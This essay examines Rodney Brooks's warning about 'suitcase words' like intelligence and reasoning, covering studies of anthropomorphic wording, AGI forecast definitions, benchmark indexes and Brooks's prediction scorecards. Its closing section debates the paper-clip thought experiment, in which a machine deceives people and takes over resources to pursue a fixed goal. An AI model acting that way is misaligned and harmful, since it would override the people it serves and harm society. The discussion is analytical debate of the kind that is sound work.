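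The mathematical results of 2026 show that AI can answer new problems correctly. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in theoretical computer science, along with a version for the proof-checking program Lean. Scott Aaronson reported in "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026) that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz said the proof contains a completely new construction. The system could not have copied the proof from its training data, because nobody had found one before.

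A correct proof is valid however the system found it, but it doesn't show whether the system's working notes describe its search accurately or how often the system fails on other problems. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, gives two examples of the jagged abilities that The Yale Review described: AI systems have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and a simple change in word order can cause errors. These examples don't measure how common such errors are in the newest models. Measuring that would require giving the same model many versions of the same problem.

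Nguyen suggests that disputes about "intelligence" would be easier to sort out if each of its facets had a separate name. The same applies to "reasoning", since someone impressed by the Unique Games proof and someone worried about misleading intermediate steps may both be right.

### How common is human-like wording, and does it mislead?

*AnthroScore* (Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024) measures anthropomorphic language, which describes a machine in terms normally used for people. A language model estimates whether the words around a technology's name would better suit a human or a non-human. In "the system refused to answer", for example, "she" could easily replace "the system". The researchers found a steady rise in human-like framing over 15 years of research papers, with the highest levels in papers about language models. News headlines scored higher than the papers they cited, which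 supports Brooks's premise about headlines.

*Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) adapted the measure to count abstracts with at least one such sentence. Among papers that mention LLMs, the share rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024. These counts measure how common the wording is, not whether anyone draws false conclusions from it.

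Experiments have mostly found little or no immediate effect. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, showed 954 people pairs of invented products, such as two personal assistants or two health apps. In each pair, one product was randomly assigned a human-like description and the other a neutral one. Asked which product they would trust more for themselves, participants picked the one with the human-like description 51% of the time, not significantly different from chance. Words for thinking, such as "know" and "decide", had a small effect in the first round, but it largely disappeared in the second, when the researchers used those words for different products.

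In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested longer texts and a wider range of beliefs. Their analysis covered 815 people in the United States, most of whom read seven or eight pages about either LLMs or recommendation systems. Some read that nobody fully understands how LLMs "think and make the decisions they do", while others read about "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions before and after reading, on topics such as AI's effect on society and whether it would equal doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years.

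With both technologies combined, the evidence from 12 of the 13 measures favoured the conclusion that replacing human-like words with neutral ones made no difference. The other measure, about whether AI would equal teachers, was inconclusive, though it gave weak evidence of an effect for LLMs alone. A separate group of 97 people had clearly more negative views of AI's effect on society after reading warnings about its catastrophic risks, so a single reading session could change opinions.

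Hou and colleagues also tested the common worry that human-like language can make developers and institutions seem less responsible for what AI systems do, as Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) argues. Participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by their responsibility for various harms. The combined results favoured no effect of wording on where any of the three ranked.

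Labels for a whole technology may matter more. In two studies with 397 and 622 participants, Langer and colleagues (2022) found that describing an automated decision-making system with different terms, such as "artificial intelligence", "algorithm" or "computer program", changed how people judged it, including how complex and trustworthy it seemed. In September 2026 a US executive order directed federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". Litt (2026) criticised the change in *Why Trump's Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters*, arguing that public language already puts too much emphasis on intelligence.

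In a related experiment, *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 Reddit users an AI assistant with either one function or three. People who saw three functions rated the assistant as more multifunctional, but the number of functions had no other reliable effect on the six outcomes.

None of these experiments tests Brooks's warning directly. In a direct test, researchers would tell some people that a system "reasons" and others exactly which task it performed, then ask both groups what else it could do. The participants in the 2026 studies had also probably read human-like descriptions of AI for years, and one neutral text may not undo that. Still, the experiments are evidence against the claim that a single human-like description seriously misleads readers.

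### Replacing the words, or keeping them

Bender and her co-author Nanna Inie, who led the 2024 experiment, want people to change their wording anyway. In an op-ed, Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, they argue for greater accuracy in science, journalism and everyday speech. Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, offer replacements that describe what a system does and treat people, not software, as the ones who think and act. Some of their suggestions are:

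| Usual wording | Replacement |
|---|---|
| artificial intelligence | probabilistic automation |
| image recognition | image labeling |
| speech recognition | automatic transcription |
| hallucination | undesirable output |
| goal | success condition |
| ChatGPT assisted students | the students used ChatGPT |
| AI agent | probabilistic, unverified software manipulator |

Bender and Inie admit that some of their replacement terms are clunky, and they invite better ideas for "AI agent". "Image labeling" and "automatic transcription" are clear improvements, because they name the task and leave open what else the system can do. "Undesirable output" is less precise than "hallucination", the word it replaces. An insult, a badly formatted table and an invented court case are all undesirable, but people usually call only the invented case a hallucination. "Invented information" would keep that distinction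 and avoid the human comparison.

Other writers have defended mental words when they are the shortest accurate way to predict what a system will do. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", argued in his 1979 essay *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that it is legitimate to say a machine has beliefs or wants if those words convey the same information about the machine as they would about a person. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the example of a chess computer. A player can't work through all its calculations during a game, but can often predict its next move by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules.

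This defence applies to one of Mitchell's examples of misleading language. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, said of one match that AlphaGo did not think "it would win" until towards the end. AlphaGo calculated its chance of winning as it played, so the remark was a short way to say that this estimate had become high. Listeners who took it that way would have understood the program correctly, unlike any who imagined AlphaGo looking forward to victory.

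McCarthy and Dennett's defence therefore depends on which predictions people make from a word and whether they come true. It is reasonable to say that a model reasoned its way to a new proof if the proof is correct. But anyone who expects the model to complete a thousand-move puzzle, or to explain accurately how it found the proof, needs separate evidence for each.

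## What forecasters can reply

Brooks thought suitcase words did the most damage to forecasts of AGI and the Singularity. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, answered Brooks by name in 2019, but his reply was about a thought experiment in which a machine turns the world into paper clips, not about suitcase words. Readers also argued with Brooks in the comments on his 2017 essay. The people who run forecasting surveys and AI tests were not writing about Brooks, but some of their work addresses his argument.

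### Replacing the word with a test

In 2015 Brooks warned that suitcase words make it dangerous to answer the question "when will machines reach human level intelligence?" A forecaster can instead ask a question that has an operational definition of AGI and resolution criteria, which are conditions fixed in advance for counting a forecast as right or wrong. Such criteria also address another complaint in Brooks's 2017 essay, that people make irrefutable claims by crediting future AI with unlimited powers.

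The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that took this approach. In April and May 2026 the institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, about a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
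- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI in this sense before 2100 and, assuming it comes by then, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. Without that assumption, the experts' figures imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (50% of 80%). Even assuming AGI comes before 2100, the range was wide, with a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 25% chance of a date after 2065.

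People can apply these conditions without deciding whether a system thinks or understands. The conditions also show what the forecast leaves out, since a system could meet both and still be unable to make a bed. Brooks used "AGI" for agents that operate much like beings in the world, so he and the panel could give very different dates without disagreeing about any particular machine.

The definition still leaves room for judgement, because the panel itself settles the question. AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of the panellists agree that it exists, and a panellist who has forgotten the conditions may vote on a general impression. A footnote in the same report describes AGI differently, as a system that beats "the top human performance" on most non-physical work tasks. Such questions are also easy to misreport, because a forecast of what the panel will say can be mistaken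 for a forecast of what will happen. The institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, its post announcing the panel, after readers pointed out an error about this distinction.

Narrower tests leave less to opinion, and they make a forecast's errors easier to see than those of a vague prediction that AGI is coming soon. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a software task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate drops below a set level. At the start of the survey, the longest such task at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how long it would be by the end of 2026, and the median expert said 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was most of the predicted increase, with more than seven months of the forecast period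 left.

But a system can pass a test without having the ability it is meant to measure, as the "reading comprehension" benchmarks showed. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the newsletter Latent Space reported that the model had scored 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark and that OpenAI's Greg Brockman had said AGI was here. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that in November the researcher Ethan Mollick called another model, Claude Fable 5.2, "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI". Neither a benchmark score nor a label shows that a system meets the panel's conditions, which cover whole occupations. Conditions that broad are harder to meet by a trick but also harder to check, because nobody can easily test a system in every office job.

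The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, avoids words like "understand" by basing its definition on what a company would do. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes an "Automated Coder" as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. But no company is likely to face that choice, so someone has to estimate what it would decide, and the group's original model used METR's measurements for that estimate.

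A definition also needs to say how often the system must succeed. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is much clearer than "intern" alone, but it gives no success rate. In October, OpenAI's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. That is consistent with the definition, but someone who pictured a human intern might have expected a higher figure.

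Forecasters can ask sceptics for the same precision. A commenter on *Don't expect AGI anytime soon*, a post by a sceptic other than Brooks, asked the author to set aside the word "intelligence" and name one specific capability that machines would need in order to take over or wipe out humanity, and that had a good chance of existing in 500 years but none by 2043. The author conceded that "intelligence" was not well defined but defended arguing about meanings. Brooks has also used the undefined word in forecasts. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI* he says that in surveys about human-level intelligence, he usually predicts it will take ten or twenty times longer than the next most pessimistic person does. The gap may come partly from a different idea of "human level".

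### How Brooks's examples have aged

Brooks's point that a machine result is only a "narrow sliver" of a human ability was a useful correction in 2017, but repeating it can become a habit. Someone who calls every new result a sliver will not notice when machines acquire more of the abilities that a suitcase word covers.

Brooks's examples show how much has changed. One was that no program understood a page of code as well as a beginning student. "Understand" here could mean explaining what the code does, predicting its output, finding a mistake or adding a feature. AI systems in 2026 do all of these far better than such a student. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model can install and test software on its own and troubleshoot problems it sees on the screen. Current models also take pictures and text together, and routinely answer the Frisbee questions that the image labellers of 2017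 could not.

Both statements described the systems of the time, so later progress does not make them false. But Brooks also offered his 2017 programming example as a sign that AI was a long way from writing AI systems better than people do. Nine years later, agents do part of OpenAI's research, although OpenAI says people still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. A reader who used the example to judge how far off such AI was would have expected much slower progress.

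Sceptics can guard against this by saying in advance what would count as more than a sliver. If answering six questions about a Frisbee would have impressed them in 2017, it should still count for something once a machine can do it.

### Brooks's scorecards

Brooks has taken more risks with his own forecasts than most critics have. On 1 January 2018 he posted dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, and he promised to review them every year until 2050. For some he gave the earliest year he thought something could happen, for others he gave a year by which he thought it would happen, and others he marked "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050.

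In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that his predictions had held up pretty well but he had been a little too optimistic overall. On LLMs he gave himself a "no and yes". He had correctly predicted that the next big thing in AI would win general acceptance no earlier than 2023, and that somebody had already written the key paper. But he had no idea that the next big thing would be LLMs, and he admits that he was lucky with the date.

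In January 2025 he had added a category called "hemming and hawing". It covers cases where something seems to have happened sooner than he predicted, but companies have not delivered what they originally promised. His main example is the self-driving car. The term once meant a car, perhaps a family's own, that needed no driver on board and no remote driver. It now usually means a taxi service with nobody at the wheel. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a review from the summer, lists three groups of people who help Waymo's taxis:

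- Customer agents take calls from passengers.
- Remote staff tell a car what to do when it is unsure, for example at a traffic light that has lost power.
- Gig workers close doors that passengers leave open.

During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. They sometimes sent staff a request for confirmation first, and so many requests came in at once that waiting cars blocked intersections. Brooks concluded that Waymo had too few people on duty. Someone who took "self-driving" to mean that a car never needs help would have misunderstood how the service works, which is the kind of mistake Brooks warns about.

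The category also makes his predictions harder to score. He predicted that a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points would not operate in a major US city before 2032. Many Waymo passengers would say that one already does. Whether Brooks was wrong depends on whether a taxi with remote helpers is "driverless", and he decided how to treat such cases years after making the prediction. He also predicted that such services would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. But in the summer he agreed to count cars with remote helpers for this prediction, which makes it more likely to fail. He still expects to be right, because Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned to serve ten in 2026.

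A good record on Brooks's predictions is only weak evidence for his warning about suitcase words. Most of them concern deployment, such as when electric cars will make up 30% of US sales or when robots will carry parcels through the front door. Brooks says that research ideas, hype and large-scale deployment move at very different speeds. He could be right that factories and cities change slowly and still underestimate how quickly software gains new abilities.

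A few of the remaining predictions do concern abilities, and they need the kind of test that forecasters have tried to write. Brooks expects no robot that "seems as intelligent, as attentive, and as faithful, as a dog" before 2048. He does not expect to live to see one with "any real idea about its own existence". Two people could watch the same robot and disagree about whether it met either description.

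### Can one number describe a machine's ability?

Some forecasts treat intelligence as a quantity that goes up. In *Superintelligence* (2014) the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort and skill put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the system does the work itself, its optimization power may grow in proportion to its intelligence, which then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant. Lipton and Steinhardt objected that this model of growth assumes that suitcase words like "intelligence" can be measured with a single number. Suppose a system becomes better at mathematics but no better at planning experiments. We cannot tell from the model whether its intelligence has risen, or whether its next improvement will come any faster.

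Forecasters can reply that a single number is useful if abilities rise together. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The group assumes that each model has one general level of ability and each benchmark its own difficulty, then finds the values that best fit the scores. The index works well for tracking progress over the years because newer models have generally improved on many benchmarks at once.

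Epoch's overall index works less well for comparing models of the same age. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports an overall score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. When Epoch calculated the index from mathematics benchmarks alone, Astra set a record of 170. On software engineering it scored 164, behind Fable's 167, so no single scale can rank the two models correctly in both subjects.

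Tests on real work can separate models that have similar benchmark scores. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives three reasons why benchmark scores can overstate how useful models are. Benchmarks often compare models with earlier AI instead of with people, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test. Epoch therefore gave models some of its own tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied on the index, but Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points below Fable. The tasks all came from one organisation, so the gap might differ elsewhere.

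OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) describes similarly uneven results within one company. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, called the second result a stumble on core software engineering. These results are weaker evidence against a single scale than the reversed order of Astra and Fable. The coding tasks may be harder, and a system with one general ability would also do worse on harder tasks, but a difference in difficulty cannot explain the reversal.

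In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell answers the writer Kevin Kelly, who had argued that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has more than one dimension. Russell notes that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so by Kelly's argument it would be meaningless to call people smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive only because people let them. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that unpacking "intelligence" makes powerful machines impossible. It does not justify measuring intelligence with a single number, because the example depends on which abilities people have more of, not on an average across all abilities.

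An average could be seriously misleading under the panel's definition of AGI. The definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so a system's weakest area determines when it qualifies. An index can keep rising because of gains in mathematics while the system still fails to qualify because of one occupation.

### The paper-clip machine

In the thought experiment, people give a very capable machine the single goal of making as many paper clips as possible, and it turns everything it can reach into paper clips. Brooks dismissed this in 2017 because he thought no program could be smart enough to invent ways of subverting human society to achieve its goals "without understanding the ways in which it was causing problems for those same humans".

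Russell quoted the passage and replied that, given how Brooks had set up the case, such a program was not only possible but inevitable. If the best plan for reaching a goal causes problems for people, then the people who set the goal must have left out something they value. The machine may know that its plan causes those problems, but it will still carry out the plan because nothing in its goal gives it a reason to avoid them.

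A reader of Brooks's essay had made much the same objection in the comments, and Brooks's answer is the best defence of his view. He wrote that to take everything from human society, the machine would have to trick people into giving it things they would not naturally give, and so would have to understand what people want and need. The reader accepted this but replied that the machine would still have no reason to care.

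"Smart" is a suitcase word in this dispute, and Brooks's defence connects three of the abilities it covers: making effective plans, predicting how people will react and knowing what will harm them. A machine that outwits people probably needs all three, but it could have them without any motive to avoid the harm. A successful con artist, for example, understands a victim's hopes very well and harms the victim anyway. The researcher whom Brooks was criticising had also separated ability from motive, saying that the machine could invent incredible technologies while its decisions remained "just plain dumb".

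Brooks could strengthen his defence by adding that a machine that understands people well enough to deceive them also understands that whoever asked for paper clips did not want the world destroyed. Engineers might be able to use that understanding to build a machine that aims at what people mean instead of at a literal instruction. This would make the danger easier to avoid, but only if they succeeded in giving the machine that aim. Russell's "inevitable" is also too strong as a forecast. It applies to a machine that single-mindedly pursues a fixed goal with something important missing, and whether anyone will build one is a separate question.

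Brooks also had reasons for doubting the scenario that do not depend on the word "smart". He expected people to meet less capable troublesome machines first and to adapt. He also thought that a program could not easily take over factories where changing the controls takes weeks of planning and rewiring by hand. People can check both claims without settling what intelligence is.
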